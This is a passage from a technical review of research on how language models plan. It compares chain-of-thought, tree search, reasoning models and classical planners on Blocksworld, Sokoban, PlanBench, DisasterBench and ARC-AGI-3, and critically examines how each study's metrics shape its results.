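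Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, found that examples with descriptions similar to the problem's can mislead the model, because their plans may be very different. They instead choose examples whose plans are similar.

### More executable plans, but not more valid ones

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) argue in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* that validity is too strict a measure to show partial progress, and cite the results of Stechly and colleagues as an example of progress it can miss. They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 problems in each of eight planning domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They then tested it on plans of 17 to 32 actions and on two unseen domains, the Tower of Hanoi and a storage problem.

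Their chain-of-thought is in the training data, not the prompt. In one version, the training plans include the preconditions before every action and the effects after it. In another, they repeat the goal and include the number of steps remaining. The figures are percentages of plans, averaged over domains.

| What the training plans contain | Longer plans: executable | Longer plans: valid | New domains: executable | New domains: valid |
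|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 48.3 | 35.0 | 75.5 | 0 |
| Preconditions and effects | 43.0 | 29.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Goal and steps remaining | 18.7 | 12.1 | 53.4 | 5.5 |
| All of these | 39.3 | 23.8 | 90.8 | 0 |

On new domains, writing out preconditions and effects made every plan executable, but none of the plans reached the goal. Huang and colleagues count the executability as progress that a validity score doesn't capture. This gain may be less useful than it looks, because a model can produce a long executable plan for the Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disc back and forth. Huang and colleagues ignore plans of three actions or fewer so that an empty plan doesn't count as executable, but this doesn't exclude long plans that make no progress toward the goal.

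On longer plans, the written steps lowered both measures. Huang and colleagues suspected that the steps worked only at the lengths the model had seen in training. To test this, they supplied the first 15 correct actions of each long plan, so that the rest was a familiar length. The model trained with all the annotations then rose from 23.8% valid plans, the lowest score among the versions compared, to 54.2%, the highest.

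The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that chains of thought stop helping when plans are much longer than the examples. They disagree about whether an executable plan that misses the goal deserves any credit. Huang and colleagues used partial credit to train the model further. An invalid plan earned a reward equal to the length of the longest unbroken stretch it shared with a correct plan, divided by the correct plan's length. The share of valid plans rose from 34.8% to 41.5% on longer problems and from 0% to 12.5% on new domains, so rewarding partly correct plans led to more correct ones.

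No version produced an executable plan, let alone a valid one, on problems with disguised names. In Blocksworld itself, the share of valid plans after ordinary training fell from 98.5% at familiar lengths to 13.5% at longer ones.

### Tree search on formal problems

Bohnet and colleagues ran tree search only on scheduling meetings and planning trips. On Blocksworld they varied the number of worked examples, so those results don't test tree-of-thought prompting, though they are sometimes read that way. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, then stopped improving. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from almost zero to 43% with 200.

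The experiments on meeting problems compared a weaker model using tree-of-thought and Monte Carlo tree search with stronger models that answered directly. The weaker model is named as Gemma 2 27B in the main text but as Gemini 1.0 M in the appendix. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 1 worked example | 4 worked examples | 10 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-thought, weaker model | 29 | 33 | 31 |
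| Monte Carlo tree search, weaker model | 28 | 39 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, direct | 39 | 50 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 19 | 64 | 71 |

The weaker model failed outright without search, so search clearly helped it. But examples in the prompt helped the stronger models far more than they helped the search. A method in which the model debates an answer with itself did about as well as Monte Carlo tree search, although it doesn't explore a tree. These problems have no sequence of actions to replay, so the results show little about whether tree search produces valid plans.

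Hamm and Ajanovic tested tree search on 50 Blocksworld problems whose solutions have at most eight actions. They used Qwen3 14B, a small open model that can write out long reasoning before it answers, and ran it with this thinking mode off and on.

| Method | Solved, thinking off | Tokens per problem | Solved, thinking on | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 3 of 50 | not reported | 23 of 50 | not reported |
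| Depth-first tree search | 7 | 231,000 | 47 | 330,000 |
| Tree search with pruning | 5 | 146,000 | 42 | 18,000 |

With thinking off, tree search solved four more problems than a direct prompt, which could be chance. With thinking on, it solved twice as many, but used enough compute for many direct attempts. The direct prompt may also have faced harder problems, because Hamm and Ajanovic mention the limit of eight actions only for the tree search. The baseline figures they report with their breadth-first results are identical to those for a test of competition mathematics, probably because of a copying error.

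To prune, the model is given the states already visited and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the new one is novel. This cut token use by a factor of 18 but solved five fewer problems. The model mostly recognized exact repeats. On a harder test, where no state was a repeat but the classical rule would have pruned all of them, it was right at most once in 50 cases. In Blocksworld, a few lines of code could compare states exactly without using any tokens, so the model's judgement is useful mainly where states have no fixed format.

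Hamm and Ajanovic also measured how often the model named an allowed next action. With thinking off, it did so in 23 of 50 cases. It often tried to pick up a block that was standing on another, which the rules count as unstacking. The tree search solved no problems until they added an example of this distinction to the prompt. With the example, the model named an allowed action in 40 of 50 cases with thinking off and in all 50 with thinking on. At 40 in 50, an eight-action plan would be executable only about 17% of the time if the model never backtracked. The search gained almost nothing from choosing among unreliable steps, but it succeeded once the steps became reliable.

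In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) show the same weakness in grid navigation. DeepSeek V3 has to find a path between two rooms joined by a doorway on an 8×8 grid without walking through walls. Kumar and Cohen call an executable plan "valid" and a valid plan "successful", but the table uses the standard terms. Its figures are percentages of 100 problems.

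| Method | Grid: executable | Grid: valid | Blocksworld: executable | Blocksworld: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 16 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Vote among five chains | 59 | 45 | 31 | 31 |
| Five rounds of self-correction | 51 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Tree-of-thought, prompt only | 33 | 12 | 50 | 40 |
| L-ICL, 60 training problems | 89 | 89 | 68 | 66 |

On the grid, about two thirds of the executable plans from the tree-of-thought prompt never reached the goal, compared with a quarter of those from voting. On Blocksworld, the tree-of-thought prompt produced four times as many valid plans as a direct prompt. But the model explored and pruned branches itself in response to a prompt, with no program to run the search or store the tree, so the 12% is weak evidence about how well a search like the one Yao and colleagues ran would work.

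Kumar and Cohen's own method, localized in-context learning (L-ICL), corrects single steps. The model writes its plan as a series of calls to named functions, such as one that lists the allowed moves from a cell. A simulator finds the first wrong output, and L-ICL adds the correct one to the prompt, for example that only north and south are possible from cell (3, 4). With about 2,000 characters of these corrections, drawn from 60 training problems, 89% of the model's plans were valid, compared with 9% when it was given 20,000 characters of retrieved complete solutions to similar problems.

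These corrections describe particular cells, and L-ICL reached 63% even when the prompt contained no map. The test problems therefore probably had the same walls as the training problems, with new start and goal positions. If so, the examples closely resembled the test problems in layout, though not in their solutions.

Executable plans did not always reach the goal. In Sokoban, where the model also has to push a box, L-ICL raised the share of executable plans from 19% to 46%, but the share of valid plans only from 13% to 20%. Pushing a box into a corner is allowed but can make the goal unreachable, so a list of allowed moves doesn't prevent this mistake. A search that reliably evaluates partial solutions should help here, but the prompt-only tree search produced no executable plans for Sokoban.

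### A missing procedure or unreliable steps?

Stechly and colleagues hold that these prompts elicit no general planning procedure, and their best evidence is the renamed problems. Another explanation is that prompting and search help when steps are easy for the model to propose and check, which is close to what Kang and colleagues argue from learning theory. This explanation accounts for the large gain on the Game of 24, where the rules are hard to break, and for Hamm and Ajanovic's result that tree search became useful only once individual steps were reliable. It also fits the success of the universal algorithm, which replaces a hard choice of actions with an easy one.

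The renamed problems are harder to explain by how easy each step is. A program can check "attack" against the rules in the prompt as easily as "pick up", but GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original names and 1 with the new ones. The steps must have become harder for the model although the rules stayed the same. If steps are easy only when their words are familiar, then success depends on resemblance to the training text, which is much of what Stechly and colleagues claim. The two explanations still lead to different advice. If single steps are the obstacle, correcting them or checking them with a program should let a model plan further, as it did on the 8×8 grid. If the model has no procedure, then even with correct steps it will make allowed moves without reaching the goal, as Qwen2-7B did on the Tower of Hanoi.

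## What changes when the model already reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before it answers, whatever the prompt. Its developer trained it to do this, usually by rewarding correct final answers, which makes the reasoning that leads to them more likely. Companies often hide the intermediate text or show users only a summary.

GPT-4 answered input-output prompts without writing any intermediate steps. A reasoning model writes such steps before its answer even with the same kind of prompt, so input-output prompting is no longer a baseline without reasoning. These steps also differ from those in a prompted chain of thought, because no worked example fixes their length or form. The model can try several first moves, drop the ones that fail and check the result.

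Some models let the user limit this reasoning or switch it off, as Hamm and Ajanovic did with Qwen3 14B. Chain-of-thought can therefore be a setting as well as a prompting method, which makes the old labels ambiguous. "Direct" can mean that the model didn't reason, or only that the prompt didn't mention reasoning. "Chain-of-thought" can mean that the model's reasoning was switched on, that the prompt told it to think step by step, or that the prompt included worked examples with steps.

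### o1 on PlanBench

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, and a smaller version, o1-mini. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested both on PlanBench, which includes the 600 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 had solved about a third of those problems. The results below come from prompts without worked examples. The first two columns of figures are percentages of valid plans.

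| Problems | o1-mini | o1-preview | Seconds per problem, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56.6 | 97.8 | 40 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 19.1 | 52.8 | 83 |
| Blocksworld, random names | 3.5 | 37.3 | 111 |
| Logistics | not tested | 94 | 84 |
| Logistics, random names | not tested | 52 | 167 |

Before o1-preview, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and no model reached 5% when the problems used misleading names. GPT-4 needed the elaborate worked examples of Sel, Jia and Jin to get above 80% on ordinary Blocksworld, whereas o1-preview needed none. A worked example lowered o1-preview's score on the problems with misleading names from 52.8% to 41.6%.

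Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved every problem in about an eighth of a second. The random names may not be the only cause of the drop, since those prompts gave the rules in PDDL and the others gave them in English.

o1-preview still did poorly on problems that need longer plans. It solved 26 of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, and most of those 26 need fewer than 28 actions.

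Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the goals of 100 small problems so that no plan could meet them, which an exhaustive search of the states would confirm. o1-preview correctly labeled 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. In one answer, it counted a goal as met because the condition had been true earlier in the plan. When the names in the problems were random, it also labeled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

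### Level with a classical planner

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks, some with plans of over 1,000 actions. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that no model could have seen the solutions during training.

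The prompt contained the formal rules, the task, a checklist of common mistakes, two solved problems from other domains and an instruction to return only a plan, which makes it an input-output prompt. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner or model | Tasks solved (of 360) | With random names |
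|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Earlier studies of language models usually used the planner LAMA as their standard, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

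GPT-5 and LAMA solved about the same number of tasks in total, but LAMA solved more in five of the eight domains. In Rovers, where planetary rovers collect samples and send back data, LAMA solved 34 tasks and GPT-5 solved 14. GPT-5 made up the difference in two domains whose plans repeat a few actions many times. In Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, it solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15.

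Renaming everything in the planning tasks reduced the number solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2023, GPT-4 had lost nearly all of its Blocksworld score after renaming, which was the best evidence that models had no planning procedure of their own. That evidence is much weaker for the strongest models of 2026.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, despite the disguised names, so the model may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never identified the other four domains, but in those it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names.

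In its reasoning on Blocksworld problems, the model often started by putting every block on the table. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had to write this strategy into GPT-4's prompt in 2024.

With one attempt per task, differences of a few tasks within a domain mean little. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and 35 with the real ones, although random names are very unlikely to have helped. The models also used far more computation than the planners, which typically finished within seconds on one processor core.

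### Do models find the shortest plan?

Putting every block on the table gives a valid plan, but often a longer one than necessary. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plans. They start from the result of Corrêa and colleagues, but say that Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched LAMA, when it solved 43 fewer tasks than LAMA did.

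Their goals mention only a few target blocks, which start out buried in tall towers. If no two targets share a tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

C = Σ 2 × d(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the sum runs over all targets, and n is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target after the first takes two actions to pick up and stack. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

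Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and the problem, and compared it with two planners, LAMA and an A* search that guarantees a shortest plan whenever it finishes. A* solved no problems. LAMA reached its limit at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found some shortest plans with more than 100. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, LAMA had solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

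When Bohnet and colleagues increased the number of targets, with one target per tower, about 58% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were valid, and it found a shortest plan for 21% of all problems. Nearly two thirds of its valid plans were therefore too long. With two targets in each tower, it solved about as many problems but found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The paper describes the model as following the theoretical minimum almost perfectly, but these results are weaker than that description suggests.

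In the problems with one target per tower, the planner doesn't have to choose between alternatives, because clearing each target and then stacking them is the shortest plan. When two targets share a tower, the planner has to consider how clearing one affects the other. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have applied a good procedure without checking whether a shorter plan existed.

The model's successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the shortest plan, regardless of problem size. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model simulates the moves one after another in writing. A search that weighed many alternatives would probably need more tokens per action as the number of alternatives grew.

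They also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at about 90 targets and failed consistently above 150.

### Counting steps in a corridor

Sokoban normally requires hard choices, because one bad push can make the goal unreachable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes these choices, so the only difficulty left is the length of the plan. Its maps are corridors one square wide, with the worker at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

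The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b) attempted each map eight times. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the one shortest solution character by character. Accuracy was high on short corridors and fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to counting errors. If a model miscounts with probability p at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability (1 − p)^ℓ. At p = 2%, accuracy would be 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. But this curve falls fastest at the start, so it doesn't explain why accuracy stayed high on short corridors before it dropped. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens.

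Monti and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini describe the map in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner. This helped only modestly. The planner solved the problems it received, but many descriptions gave the wrong corridor length.

SokoBench presents each map as a drawing made of characters, with spaces for the floor. The formal tasks of Corrêa and colleagues name every square, so a model can follow a path without counting spaces. GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks in this form, some with many boxes. SokoBench therefore probably measures how well a model reads a map more than how far ahead it can plan.

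### One planning ability or two?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested parts of planning separately using ACPBench-Hard, which has 130 questions for each of eight tasks. One task is to list the actions that the current state allows, and another is to work out the state that follows an action. Other tasks concern whether a fact can ever become true. Still others concern landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. If A is on B and the goal is to put C on B, "B is clear" is a landmark.

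Eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered under three conditions, with some gaps:

- **Direct:** the examples in the prompt showed only final answers.
- **Chain-of-thought:** the examples showed reasoning, and the model's thinking mode was on.
- **Scratchpad:** the model worked as an agent that could read and write files. It kept one file each for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers.

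With the scratchpad, the model has to run the tree search itself, using files to store what a program would otherwise keep in memory. The scratchpad did not improve on chain-of-thought for seven of the eight models that could use it. Many of its answers were incomplete even after several rounds of updating the files.

To find out whether the questions measure one ability, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

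p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With two abilities that a question requires together, the probability is a product:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

A model with a 90% chance on one factor and a 20% chance on the other would succeed 18% of the time, because strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

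Huang and colleagues found that a statistical model that multiplies two abilities fitted the answers best on two standard measures that penalize extra parameters. The first ability, operational reasoning, covers single actions and their effects. The second, structural enumeration, covers what is reachable. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly changed structural enumeration. The statistical case for two abilities is sound, but the practical gain is small. On answers held back from the fitting, the two-ability version predicted 86.1% correctly and the one-ability version 84.7%.

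An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B may help explain the structural weakness. On questions about reachable facts, the model scored 56.9% with chain-of-thought and 70.0% when the prompt included a correct list of everything reachable. When it had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the program encoded the problem incorrectly. In the 325 cases where the program was correct, so was the answer. GPT-4 wrote correct search code for the Game of 24, but only after its mistakes were corrected by a person or through a set of tests.

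The list helped on only one of the three structural tasks. It left the landmark score nearly unchanged (52.3% against 53.8%) and raised the score for reachable actions only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 have produced plans of several hundred actions, which makes it doubtful that structural ability stays flat at that scale. A model can also write a valid plan without being able to list every reachable action.

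### Exact match and a sudden collapse

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting on 14 recent models. Each of the 233 tasks describes a situation after a disaster, and the model has to plan which of 26 tools to use, in what order and on which data. The plans have 1 to 9 steps, 2.5 on average.

The direct prompt had no worked examples, the chain-of-thought prompt had two, and the ReAct prompt had four. ReAct alternates written thoughts with choices of tool. The tree search ran two rounds, generated seven candidates in each, and kept only the best one (b = 1). It took about 24 calls per task. The figures are percentages of plans that matched the reference plan exactly.

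| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Tree-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.5 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1 | 62.7 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9 | 36.1 | 50.2 | 61.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 18.9 | 36.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 44.9 | 51.4 | 46.9 | 54.3 |

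Tree-of-thought was the best method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it led chain-of-thought by only two tasks (171 against 169) in a single run. Across all 14 models, it did better than chain-of-thought for three, the same for one and worse for ten.

The chain-of-thought prompt raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking by about nine points, although both are reasoning models. The instruction to think step by step can't have added much to what they already do. The prompt's two worked examples are a more likely cause, since they show the exact format a plan must follow.

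The format matters a great deal here because Chen and colleagues count a plan as correct only if it has the same number of steps as the reference and every step has the same tool, inputs, outputs and links to earlier steps. GPT-4's six-action Blocksworld plan was valid but would have failed by this standard. Chen and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that experts checked every task against its plan and that later tools need the outputs of earlier ones.

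That holds for a chain of steps, but 32 of the tasks branch. Suppose a plan restores a blurred photograph, then counts the people in it and detects objects in low light. The last two steps both use the restored photograph, and neither depends on the other. Swapping them doesn't change the result, but exact match still counts the swapped plan as wrong.

It also rejects a plan that contains the whole reference plan and then continues. Such plans make up 15.6% of the tree-of-thought failures and 11.9% of the chain-of-thought failures. If they counted as correct, the averages would be about 55% for tree-of-thought and 57% for chain-of-thought, and the gap would shrink from 4.6 points to about 2. No program ran the plans, so nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

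The largest drop caused by a prompt was for DeepSeek-V3.2, which fell from 57.9% to 36.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a clash between writing free text and writing a plan in a strict format. In 114 of the 233 tasks, the first mistake was what they call a parameter error. But only 12 of the model's failed plans had the right tools and step numbers throughout, so most of the 114 also had another fault.

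A step with the wrong number also counts as a "parameter error", and the required format numbers steps from 0. If the model reasoned about "step 1" and "step 2" and then numbered its plan from 1, otherwise correct plans would have failed with parameter errors. This explanation is consistent with the published figures but can't be confirmed from them.

When Chen and colleagues forced the output to be valid JSON, the format of the plans, the score rose to 62.2%. They conclude that the reasoning had been sound. But such a setting usually prevents the model from writing free text before the plan, so this run may show what two worked examples achieve without visible reasoning.

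*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used a validator to check every plan against formal rules, which avoids the problems of exact match. The value of prompting again depended on the model. Chain-of-thought and a related prompt raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, but no prompt beat direct prompting for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Success varied more between models than between prompts.

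### When the model has to discover the rules

In all these tests, the prompt contains the available actions or tools. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead requires models to search for them. Each of its 327 retail tasks requires a series of tools from a collection of 1,665, and the model sees only the tools its searches return. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks, but 11.4% when the program also replaced tools with failing or misleading ones so that only the longest route to a solution remained.

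Spatial puzzles are still hard for some of the strongest models of late 2026. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about spatial relations such as enclosure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. It scored 81.9% on the easy ones, compared with 99.9% for people.

The software around a model, called the harness, can change its score as much as the prompt does. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by acting. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

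The adapted run was cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000, so the extra points didn't come from a larger budget. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained even more in relative terms. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its score. In one game the model solved all six levels, but no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

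Tree-of-thought prompting also drops the model's earlier text between calls. This does no harm in the Game of 24, because the remaining numbers and the fixed rules determine everything that can still happen. But in ARC-AGI-3, the current screen doesn't show the rules the model has worked out. GPT-6 Astra wrote them down in its own logical shorthand. A harness that drops the earlier reasoning can lose whatever the model didn't copy into its notes.
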